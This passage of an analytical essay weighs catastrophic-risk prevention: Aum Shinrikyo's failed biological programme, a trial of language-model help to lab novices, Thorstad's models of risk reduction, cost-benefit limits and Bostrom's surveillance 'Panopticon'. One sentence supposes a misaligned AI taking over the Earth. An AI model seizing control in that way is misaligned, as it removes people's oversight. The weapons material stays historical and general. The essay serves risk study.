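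Aum's chemists did better, producing enough sarin, a nerve agent, for two major attacks that killed about twenty people in total. The second, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killed a dozen people and injured more than a thousand. Tucker (2016), in *Toxic Terror*, judges that a conventional bombing would probably have killed more people than this one did. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* argues that purer sarin and a better means of spreading it could have caused tens of thousands of casualties. Even if all of them had died, the toll would have been less than a ten-thousandth of the 1.2 billion deaths in Bostrom's threshold.

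According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said when he presented the study that a trained chemist can follow a recipe but that growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel". Bleek similarly notes that the cult's chief biologist knew viruses but had no practical experience with bacteria. He could not grow the right bacterium even with a staff and millions of dollars, so five papers on genetic techniques are weak evidence that someone could make a weapon.

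Bleek also concludes that the biological programme would have failed at several stages. Even if the cult had obtained a dangerous strain, it would have struggled to grow it. If it had succeeded, its members would almost certainly have infected themselves, and their sprayers would still have reached few other people. If such obstacles were independent, a group with an even chance of clearing each of four would clear them all one time in sixteen. They are not independent if the same weakness causes every failure. Bleek blames Aum's bungling about as much as the inherent difficulty of the task, so a better-run group might do better at every stage.

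Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, and botulinum toxin never does, so an attacker has to deliver either one to every victim. As Sotos observes, a contagious pathogen would reach some victims by spreading between people, so Aum's trouble with sprayers is less reassuring about a pandemic than about an anthrax attack. On the other hand, Aum's experience does not show that any private group could create a pathogen capable of killing billions, since Aum failed at something much easier.

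### Novices with a language model

A lack of practical skill might become less of an obstacle if a language model could give the advice of an experienced colleague. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks modelled on those needed to produce a virus. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2 per cent of the group with language models and 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

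These percentages represent four successes in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed a large effect. A 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models may have made success much less likely or nearly tripled its probability. The trial is good evidence that the systems of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but developers have released much stronger systems since.

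The study also cannot show how much a language model would help people who are already skilled. They may gain more than novices, because they can carry out the advice and notice when it is wrong. The number of people with the full stack depends more on that gain than on whether a beginner can finish a set exercise in a laboratory that someone else has equipped. Still, a few novices finished with no help beyond the internet. If one beginner in fifteen can do that, the core sequence may not be what keeps the number of capable people low.

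### How many would want to?

Bostrom suggests that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. He argues from human variety and offers no survey or count. He thinks a randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, and he sees motives such as extortion and curiosity in malicious hackers, some of whom have cut off city services for ransom. He accepts that the number willing to use nuclear weapons must be much smaller.

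The estimate fits "easy nukes" better than a doomsday pathogen, because Bostrom is counting people who would destroy a city. An extortionist needs someone left alive to pay him, and a nationalist seeking revenge wants his own people to survive. Neither has a reason to release a disease that would kill everybody, unless he misjudges how far it will spread. So fewer people, possibly far fewer, would want to release such a pathogen than to use a nuclear bomb, even though the single-release pathogen is the threat that most needs near-total prevention.

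In *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres sorts this smaller group, the "omnicidal agents" who would kill everyone if they could, by motive. Apocalyptic terrorists believe that the world must be destroyed before it can be saved. Some misguided moralists want to end all suffering by ending all life. Radical environmentalists may see humanity as a disease of the planet, and a last group, which includes some school shooters, has private grievances against everyone. The typology makes it easier to believe that such people exist, but it does not estimate how many there are.

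Very few people are known to have acted on a wish to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom names Al-Qaeda and Aum as groups that sought both nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik recommended anthrax in his manifesto, but no evidence has emerged that he obtained any. According to Bleek, Aum's programme and the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 are the only two known private efforts to make and spread anthrax or any airborne biological weapon.

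These cases give a rough lower figure. If a hundred people worldwide have seriously pursued weapons of this kind in the past generation, that is about one in 80 million. This figure probably understates the number who would act if the means were easy to get, since most people don't spend years on a project that looks hopeless. But it may also include some who wanted a weapon only to threaten with.

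### Are the willing usually incompetent?

A natural objection to Bostrom is that few people are both willing and able to cause a catastrophe. Most terrorists have political aims that a global catastrophe would defeat, and governments can deter or bargain with them. The few who want catastrophe for its own sake tend to be isolated or disturbed, and becoming a good molecular biologist takes years of work among colleagues who might notice something wrong.

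Aum partly supports this objection, since whatever made its members willing to end the world may also have made them plan badly. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, changed its priorities on a whim, and the members who worked on weapons also looked into plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and machines for causing earthquakes. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses that the programme failed despite impressive resources and dedicated staff.

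But the cult also shows how one fanatic can use other people's skills. Only about a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks. Others staffed the production plants, probably often without knowing what the plants were for. A catastrophe may therefore need one willing leader and a few loyal experts, rather than a large team with a shared goal. Some people may also acquire the necessary skills because they want to do harm. Sotos points out that a single capable person who is certain to act would reduce the survival time in his model to zero.

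The residual's membership also changes over time. In 1985, Asahara predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers would help to avert. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The turning point seems to have been a humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary election. By then the cult had killed a disillusioned member, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and baby son. Someone counting the world's would-be destroyers in 1985 would have had no reason to include Asahara or his followers.

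### Studying the residual and mapping the urn

Ćirković makes a similar complaint about the whole debate. He warns against treating the residual as a fixed group of people, and wants researchers to find out which experiences bring people into it. His own hypothesis is that totalitarianism is a major cause. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, mass surveillance could be self-defeating, because a state that grows more oppressive to stop the residual would add to it.

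A novel can suggest this mechanism but cannot show how common it is, and Ćirković does not estimate the size of the residual. Aum and Breivik both came from democracies. Ćirković could reply that he also means totalitarian ideologies and movements, which arguably include Aum, a cult that killed a member for trying to leave. But that broader definition makes it harder to see what a government could do to reduce the residual beyond what it already does about violent extremism.

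His other proposal is that researchers study capability by drawing up a "tech tree" like those in strategy games, which show what each invention requires and what it makes possible. Ćirković thinks the tree could leave out much of the detail, just as a good mechanic doesn't need to know every part of a car, only which groups of parts do what and which are likely to fail. It would draw on patent analysis, expert surveys, simulations and "exploratory engineering", the study of what known physics would allow people to build.

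The technologies most in need of mapping are hard to map because nobody has foreseen them. Ćirković answers that experts have often called something impossible shortly before someone did it, and puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. That is a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that a map could be complete enough to replace other protection. A useful map would also be dangerous, because it would amount to a list of the most destructive things a person could make. Whoever held it would face Szilard's problem of how to warn people without telling them what to build. A partial and closely guarded map of biotechnology seems more realistic, and regulators could at least use it to see which experiments would increase the number of people capable of causing a catastrophe.

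### What a clean record can show

No private group has yet caused anything close to civilisational devastation. After Aum, senior American officials and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits those forecasts roughly a quarter of a century later. People who expected others to imitate Aum quickly were wrong, and anyone who reasons the same way today should be less confident.

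Thirty-one years without a catastrophe do not show that the risk is negligible. That record is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a constant risk of up to about 9 per cent a year, and a 9 per cent risk would make disaster almost certain within a century. Also, if a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so anyone able to check the record will find no such event, however great the danger was. This second point applies mainly to extinction, because a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it.

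The lack of a catastrophe so far is evidence against some combinations of inputs. If 180,000 people had each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of ending civilisation since 2008, the chance of reaching 2026 safely would have been only 4 per cent. At one in ten million it would have been 72 per cent, and at one in a billion over 99 per cent. But this record tests only the product of capability and intent. If nobody has yet had all the capabilities needed, there would have been no catastrophe however many people wanted to cause one, so we cannot infer from the record what they will do once they are able to.

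Luck and ordinary policing may also have helped. In 1990, Japanese police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know about the weapons, but the cult expected a raid, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and did not resume the biological work until 1992. Danzig compared the risk from groups like Aum to Russian roulette, in which an empty chamber is no evidence that the next one is empty.

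### The range the evidence allows

Bostrom's figure is a share of the population, but Sotos's model uses a probability per year. The share can be converted by assuming that a willing person with the necessary skill acts once in a thirty-year career. If one capable person in a million is willing, each capable person has on average about a one-in-30-million chance of acting in any year. The table shows the resulting risk over a century, pessimistically assuming that every attempt succeeds and nobody prevents any.

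| People able to end civilisation | One in 100 million willing | One in a million willing | One in 100,000 willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% | 28% |
| 180,000 | 0.6% | 45% | over 99% |
| 1.56 million | 5% | over 99% | over 99% |

The first column roughly matches the record of known attempts, and the second uses Bostrom's guess. The third covers the case where people who want to cause a catastrophe are ten times as likely as others to acquire the means. If such people are less competent than average, the correct figure is further left. The number of people capable of causing a catastrophe may still be zero, but Sotos thinks a few innovations could quickly raise it to 10,000.

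The evidence doesn't rule out the upper left or the lower right of the table, and even the cases in between differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Over the coming decades, most of the change will probably be in how many people could cause a catastrophe (the rows), since a single publication could let thousands of people do what nobody could before. Bostrom notes that the first people able to use such a discovery might all work in one type of laboratory, where closer screening of job applicants could noticeably lower the risk for a few years. Once the technique spread to the general population, there would no longer be a specific group to screen.

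## How much prevention is enough?

If the screening of laboratory staff halved the danger for a few years, whether that was enough would depend on the size of the danger and on what people wanted prevention to achieve. Some philosophers want to maximise the expected value of the whole future. Government economists compare the lives a measure saves with its cost, and safety regulators try to keep each person's risk below a fixed limit. The same measure can meet one of these standards and fall far short of another.

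### The last one per cent

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with a war that kills everybody. At today's population, the second would kill only about 80 million more people than the first. Parfit still thought it many times worse, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, while after the second nobody would ever live again.

Suppose a government builds shelters that would keep 1 per cent of humanity alive through the worst pandemic. The shelters would prevent very few of the deaths, and they would do nothing to keep the harm below Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation. On Parfit's view, however, they may save most of what was at stake if the survivors rebuild. Whether a measure is sufficient therefore depends on how much future generations count.

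In a 2013 paper, Bostrom counts future lives fully and supposes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, each for a hundred years. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives, so lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would be worth at least 100 million lives. On this reckoning, partial prevention is always worthwhile, even if it reduces the risk only slightly. But the next reduction of the same size is worth just as much, so there is no obvious point at which to stop.

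The calculation assumes that escaping one catastrophe secures the whole billion years. As Thorstad objects, that is true only if the risk in every later century is close to zero. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, people who survive this century can expect about five centuries in total, including this one. Five centuries at Bostrom's population contain five billion lives, so lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ saves 50 lives on average instead of 100 million.

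The size of the future population matters too. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born if world fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. Even with no later catastrophes, Bostrom's reduction would then save at most about 300 future lives. Nobody can be confident about birth rates centuries from now, which makes it hard to rely on either this projection or the estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives.

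### Protection for a century and protection for good

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out what reductions in risk are worth, starting from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

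v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 per cent, this is four times the value of one century, and at 0.1 per cent it is 999 times.

Now suppose that people remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The measure is therefore worth fr × v/r, or simply:

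value of protection this century = fv

The level of risk cancels out because when it is high, there is more risk to remove, but humanity is also less likely to last long afterwards. Halving a 20 per cent risk is therefore worth the same as halving a 2 per cent risk. For equal absolute reductions, though, prevention is worth less when the risk is high. Taking one percentage point off a 2 per cent risk is worth half a century, while taking one point off a 20 per cent risk is worth a twentieth of a century.

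The result is very different if people remove the same fraction f in every century. The risk falls permanently from r to (1 − f)r, so v/r becomes v/((1 − f)r), and the gain is:

value of permanent protection = (f/(1 − f)) × (v/r)

The table gives both results for a risk of 20 per cent. The last column, which is not in Thorstad's paper, applies the same model to a measure that removes only one threat, which makes up half of the total risk.

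| Share removed | All risk, this century only | All risk, every century | One threat making up half the risk, every century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1v | 0.56v | 0.26v |
| 50% | 0.5v | 5v | 1.7v |
| 90% | 0.9v | 45v | 4.1v |
| 99% | 0.99v | 495v | 4.9v |
| 100% | v | no limit | 5v |

In the third column, raising prevention from 90 to 99 per cent adds ten times as much expected survival as raising it from zero to 90, because expected survival is inversely proportional to the risk. Cutting the risk from 20 to 2 per cent lengthens expected survival from five centuries to fifty, and cutting it again to 0.2 per cent raises that to five hundred. Each further tenfold cut adds ten times as many centuries as the one before. This is the best mathematical argument for near-total prevention, and it does not depend on a threshold at 99 per cent or any other rate.

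(The f here is a share of the risk rather than of attempts. At 20 per cent the two are close, since stopping half of all attempts would cut the risk to about 10.6 per cent. When catastrophe is nearly certain they are far apart.)

But these returns come only from permanent protection. In the second column, each percentage point is worth the same. Abolishing all risk for a century is worth one v, the same as permanently reducing risk by a sixth, and abolishing it for N centuries is worth N times v. On this model, a government choosing between perfect protection for a century and a modest but permanent improvement should often choose the improvement.

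Tarsney makes the related point in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that the value of any attempt to improve the distant future depends on how long the better state would last and how long the worse state would have lasted otherwise. Extinction would certainly last, so the doubt is about whether survival would. Thorstad doubts that people alive now can control risk in the distant future, but allows that their institutions might lower it for a few centuries. The 495v in the table is for a kind of institution that nobody has ever built.

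Thorstad also considers the possibility that later centuries could be much better than this one, with more people leading longer and happier lives. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20 per cent, compared with 0.1v without growth. If value grows with the square of that number, the same reduction is worth 4.5v, and with the cube 60.5v. Growth raises the value of the reduction far more when the risk is low. At 0.2 per cent a century, the reduction is worth 49,950v if value grows with the square. So people who hope for an enormous future have a strong reason to protect it, but only if they also think that humanity is fairly likely to survive long enough to reach it.

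### What other dangers do to the gain

The last column of the table shows the effect of background risk, the risk from sources that a measure does not reduce. Suppose engineered pathogens account for ten of the twenty percentage points of risk. Preventing every one of those pandemics for ever would only double humanity's expected survival, from five centuries to ten, because the other dangers would remain. Stopping 90 per cent of them would achieve about four-fifths of that gain. Raising the rate from 99 to 100 per cent would add about ten years.

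If pathogens account for only two of the twenty percentage points of risk, eliminating them permanently is worth 0.56v, and going from preventing 99 per cent of that risk to preventing all of it is worth 0.006v. Returns therefore rise steeply only if every risk can be reduced together. Perfecting a police system that already stops almost all bioterrorists but does nothing to prevent nuclear war would add very little value.

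Thorstad's own example is a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, two researchers on biological risk. They imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1 per cent in every century for a million years, with a population of ten billion. On the highest of their three risk estimates, each year of life saved costs about 13 to 50 cents. (The draft of Thorstad's paper gives the upper figure as $5.00, but the formula gives $0.50.) Assuming a total risk of 20 per cent a century raises the cost to between $50 and $200. If the money protects only this century, the cost is between $250 and $1,000.

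These corrections change the cost more than a thousandfold, but whether the programme is worth funding still depends on what the funder counts as good value. Many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so even $1,000 is cheap for them. A donor who could save a year of life for about $100 (Thorstad's benchmark) through malaria nets or similar measures should usually do that instead. On the two lower estimates of biological risk, the century-only programme costs between $35,000 and about $3 million per year of life, and hardly any government would pay the higher figure.

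### If the danger is temporary

All of this assumes that the risk stays the same unless people reduce it. Many of those who think existential risk is high now believe it will drop to a lasting low level if humanity survives the present period. This is the time of perils hypothesis, which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised. In his account, a civilisation acquires the power to destroy itself before it learns restraint, and it either learns in time or perishes.

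If this is right, temporary protection can have lasting value because it carries people to a time when they no longer need it. Let the perilous period last N centuries at a risk of r each, and let V_safe be the value of the safe future that follows. Thorstad shows that removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f r(1 − r)^(N − 1) V_safe

The first term is always less than v. The second is the gain in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of safety, and it can be very large. If r is 20 per cent and the later risk is 0.1 per cent a century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16v if the danger lasts two centuries, 8.3v if it lasts five, 2.8v if ten, and 0.4v if twenty. For the two-century case, Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries instead of 16. The same error appears in an earlier draft, *Existential risk pessimism and the time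 of perils* (2022). The table in each draft has the correct figure, and 160 is the result for a later risk of 0.01 per cent.

Both terms are proportional to f, so half the protection is worth half as much, and the last step is worth no more than any other step of the same size. This changes somewhat if people keep up the same protection throughout the perilous period. The next table gives the chance of reaching safety in that case, again assuming a 20 per cent risk per century without protection.

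| Share of risk removed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 81% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 96% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |

If a danger lasts two centuries, removing half of the risk gives a four-in-five chance of reaching safety. If it lasts fifty centuries, removing half is almost useless, and even removing 90 per cent is more likely than not to fail. People can therefore settle for far less than near-total prevention only if they believe the time of perils will be short.

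Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. People who worry about extinction usually blame new technology, which will presumably keep advancing, so their own reasoning might suggest that the risk will rise. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad objects that neither explains how wisdom would reduce the risk by the enormous factor required. He considers international unity as an example. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people merged with all the others, its government would be responsible for the safety of twenty times as many people, and so would have up to twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. Thorstad thinks the argument needs a change orders of magnitude larger.

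Thorstad also doubts that settling other planets would end the danger. It would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risks together at about one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six for existential risks of every kind. Colonists on Mars would be little safer from a misaligned artificial intelligence that had already taken over the Earth. Thorstad leaves open one way out of the danger, in which artificial intelligence gives a single authority the power to manage every risk. But if the danger ends only because some authority becomes able to stop nearly everything, defenders of partial protection have only postponed the demand for near-total prevention.

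These are good reasons not to assume a short time of perils, but they do not show that one is extremely unlikely, and even a small probability makes a large difference. Suppose someone expects the risk to stay at 20 per cent per century for ever, but sees a 1 per cent chance that it will drop to one in a million per century after this one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 200v instead of 0.1v. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low probability of surviving for a billion years. Anyone who agrees must give some weight to a very low future risk. But then almost all the value of prevention today comes from a scenario that they think will probably not happen. Tarsney worries about such arguments when the probability is minuscule. At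 1 per cent the worry is much weaker, though people who dislike gambling may still not want to base policy on such a chance.

### Risk that keeps falling

The danger could also decline gradually instead of ending on a particular date. Let the risk in successive centuries be r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, each below 100 per cent. The chance of surviving for ever is the product of (1 − r₁), (1 − r₂), (1 − r₃) and so on. That product is greater than zero if and only if the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite.

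Suppose the risk is 10 per cent this century and halves in every century after that. The risks add up to 20 per cent, and the chance of lasting survival is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81 per cent. A constant risk of 1 per cent per century adds up without limit, so the chance of lasting survival is zero, even though survival is more likely under the constant risk for the first twenty centuries. A civilisation can therefore do well in the long run with imperfect protection today, as long as the protection keeps improving.

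If the risk falls over time, removing half of it in every century raises the chance of lasting survival from 81 to 90 per cent, and removing nine-tenths raises it to 98 per cent. If the risk stays constant, removing less than all of it leaves that chance at zero, although it can delay catastrophe by a very long time.

For practical purposes, how quickly the risk of extinction falls over the period people care about matters more than whether humanity can survive for ever. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first century, 5 per cent in the second, 3.3 per cent in the third and so on, always 10 per cent divided by the number of the century, the sum of the risks is infinite and extinction is certain eventually. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of surviving a billion years is still about 19 per cent.

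There is an economic argument that the risk of catastrophe will fall quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) built a growth model in which society divides its workers and research between consumption and safety. The risk rises with the output of consumer goods and falls with the output of the safety sector. As people grow richer, each extra purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose if they die, so it makes sense for them to spend more and more on safety. Under a range of assumptions, the risk first rises and then falls exponentially towards zero.

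Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has two main doubts about it. The first is that consumption causes carbon emissions but is not the main cause of the risk from engineered pathogens or artificial intelligence, which comes from technology itself. Safety research can also create risks. A system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it, and Ord thinks developing one would be a bad idea. The second doubt is that the model describes what an ideally managed society would spend on safety. Countries may free-ride on one another's spending, and politicians who face an election in two years may not look further ahead. The model shows how a society could make the sum of its risks finite, but it gives little reason to expect governments to do so.

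### What people would pay for their own safety

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, ask what prevention is worth only to people alive today. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Ord estimates the risk over the next hundred years at 10 per cent for artificial intelligence, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. Combined, these estimates give a 17 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. That means each American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

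Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of a set of measures for the United States, including vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. None of these requires watching every citizen. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

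To compare the two, they use the value of a statistical life, which American agencies estimate from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to reduce a small risk of death. The calculation goes like this:

1. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives on average, since a global catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine.
2. At $7 million per life, the low end of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
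3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

This benefit exceeds the cost even though every assumption behind it is deliberately cautious. About $517 billion of it goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect. With that estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, over twenty times the cost.

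The weakest input is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and judging, without a measurement, that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On the cautious figures, the measures break even if they remove about a thirtieth of the total risk. If Ord's estimates are ten times too high, the measures would have to remove about a third of it, which is much harder to believe. The case for the pandemic measures is more secure. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year even if nothing worse can happen.

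The same numbers also imply a limit to how much prevention is worthwhile. Removing the entire 1.85 per cent risk for a decade would be worth about $12 trillion to Americans on the cautious assumptions and about $30 trillion on the more generous ones. Removing the last hundredth of the risk would be worth a hundredth of that, or between $120 billion and $300 billion. By this standard, a government has done enough when the next step costs more than it is worth. If the first 90 per cent is cheap to remove and the last 1 per cent costs trillions, the government should stop well short of total prevention, even without counting the loss of privacy or asking whether some rights should never be traded away.

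Shulman and Thornley welcome this limit. If the loss of all future generations counted fully, governments would have reason to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would not tolerate that for long. Shulman and Thornley claim that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk by almost as much. This is plausible as long as the most effective measures are also fairly cheap. The claim would fail if the main danger were something like "easy nukes", where cheap measures are assumed not to work.

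### Fixed limits on risk

Regulators of dangerous industries often set a maximum permitted risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive developed its limits for nuclear power stations and later applied them more widely. It treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable, and a risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators must lower the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

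Shulman and Thornley's estimate of a 1 per cent risk of death over a decade is about one in 1,000 a year, ten times the maximum that British regulators consider tolerable. Removing 90 per cent of the risk would bring it down to that maximum, and making it broadly acceptable would require removing 99.9 per cent. If the final steps are expensive, meeting the British limits would therefore require much more prevention than the cost-benefit calculation supports. The comparison is rough, because the regulators meant the limits for a single workplace, not for every global danger combined.

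Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people die together, so dam engineers add a limit that does. Under the US Army Corps of Engineers' guideline for existing dams, a failure that kills one person is tolerable about once in 1,000 years, but one that kills a hundred people is tolerable only about once in 100,000 years. The tolerable probability is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. If the same rule were extended to eight billion deaths, the highest tolerable risk of extinction would be one in eight trillion a year.

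No policy could meet that limit, not even giving up all dangerous technology tomorrow, because natural existential risks would remain. Ord estimates those at one in ten thousand a century, or about one in a million a year, which is eight million times the limit. The engineers' rule makes sense for a dam, which its owner can strengthen, drain or decide not to build. It gives no guidance on a danger that humanity can reduce but not escape, so anyone who uses a tolerable limit to argue for near-total prevention has to explain why that limit is the right one, rather than one a million times looser.

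### Futures that are neither saved nor lost

All these standards treat survival as a single outcome, but humanity could survive in a worse condition than it might have, possibly because of strong preventive measures. William MacAskill and Assadi make this point in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which argues against Bostrom's "Maxipok", the rule of thumb that anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

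In one thought experiment, advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If the best available future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Under maxipok, the world government is still the better choice, because only the chance of survival counts.

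On these numbers, total prevention is worthwhile only if the risk it removes is greater than the share of the future's value it sacrifices. Bostrom can reply that futures of middling value are unlikely. He has suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best possible course, in which case a loss of 5 per cent would not last and survival would be almost all that mattered. MacAskill and Assadi think this is too optimistic. A dictator whose regime never ended might discover what is morally best and not care. Groups with different values might also divide up the available resources, and if some used them well and others badly, the future as a whole would fall somewhere in between. MacAskill and Assadi say they are deeply uncertain about these questions, but that uncertainty is itself a reason not to rely on every surviving civilisation turning out equally well.

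Their example depends on the risk being confined to one century. Suppose instead that the 1 per cent risk recurs in every century, and all other dangers together add another 1 per cent. The world government then raises the value of the future from 49 to 99 centuries by Thorstad's formula. A 5 per cent loss reduces that to 94, so accepting the world government would still be clearly right. If the other dangers add up to 19 per cent, the value rises only from 4 centuries to 4.05 after the loss, and a slightly larger loss would make accepting the world government a mistake.

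MacAskill and Assadi also give their governments only two options. Suppose that less drastic measures, with no lasting loss of freedom for anyone, could first lower this century's risk from 1 per cent to 0.2. The future would then be worth 99.8 without a world government. Using a world government to eliminate the remaining risk would add only 0.2 to that value and still subtract 5.

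## Could surveillance of everyone stop nearly every attempt?

MacAskill and Assadi's thought experiment takes for granted that a strong world government could reduce the risk of bioterrorism to zero. Bostrom describes the kind of system that a government might build to attempt it. His "High-tech Panopticon" takes its name from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a hidden guard could watch any inmate at any moment. It would work like this:

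1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that cover every direction. People may take it off only where other sensors can observe them, which includes most buildings and vehicles.
2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. Software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.
3. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit.
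4. The police arrest or otherwise penalise the few people who carry on after repeated warnings.

To protect privacy, the software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until investigators need them. Other software and staff watch the officers. The authorities wouldn't have to break encryption, because the cameras would show them whatever people typed or read on a screen. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers that such a system could have other uses.

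In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymised clip, and the authorities see the full version only if at least ten of them flag it for investigation. This could work quite well if the citizens judge independently. If each has a 20 per cent chance of flagging a real plot and a 5 per cent chance of flagging a harmless scene, the authorities see 99.8 per cent of plots and only 3 per cent of harmless scenes. But the result is very sensitive to the error rate. If the chance of flagging a harmless scene rises from 5 to 10 per cent, the authorities see 55 per cent of harmless scenes.

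### What it would cost

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Monitoring today's 8.2 billion people would then cost $1.15 trillion a year, still just under 1 per cent of a world output of roughly $120 trillion. He thinks the system would probably save money at that price, even if it prevented no catastrophe, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

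The $140 is a price at which the system would be affordable, not an estimate of its cost. That is 1.6 cents for each hour of each person's life, which has to cover the tag, data transmission, storage, analysis and staff. At ten cents an hour, the system would cost about $7 trillion a year, or 6 per cent of world output.

Staff costs depend mainly on how often the software raises a false alarm. If each officer spends five minutes on an alarm and works 2,000 hours a year, 125,000 officers could handle the alarms from software that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of people each day. If the software flags everyone once a month, the job would take about four million officers, and if it flags everyone once a day, 125 million. Splitting the entire $1.15 trillion among 125 million officers would pay each about $9,200 a year and leave nothing for equipment.

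### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom argues that governments may have to build such a system before they know of any threat that requires it. Building it and winning political support would each take many years, but the threat could appear within days. He imagines a leading biology laboratory publishing a paper one week and a blogger explaining the next week how anybody could use the result for mass destruction. Governments would then have to impose intense control almost immediately, and it would be too late to start installing cameras.

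Governments could instead build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom accepts that even a standby system might make oppression more likely, but he replies that building one carefully in a calm period could keep a frightened government from rushing through a more dangerous one in a crisis. He also suggests designing the system so that it operates only when several independent bodies consent.

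The argument from lead time is strong for cameras, networks and trained staff, which nobody can produce in a week. It is weaker for the part of the system that has to recognise the threat. Engineers can't show the software what preparations for an unknown weapon look like, so they would have to do this in the few hours or days after the discovery. They would also have to tell four million officers what to look for, which could spread the dangerous knowledge about as effectively as the blogger did. The designers could choose not to tell the officers why certain objects are dangerous together, but the officers would then find it harder to tell a plot from a harmless hobby.

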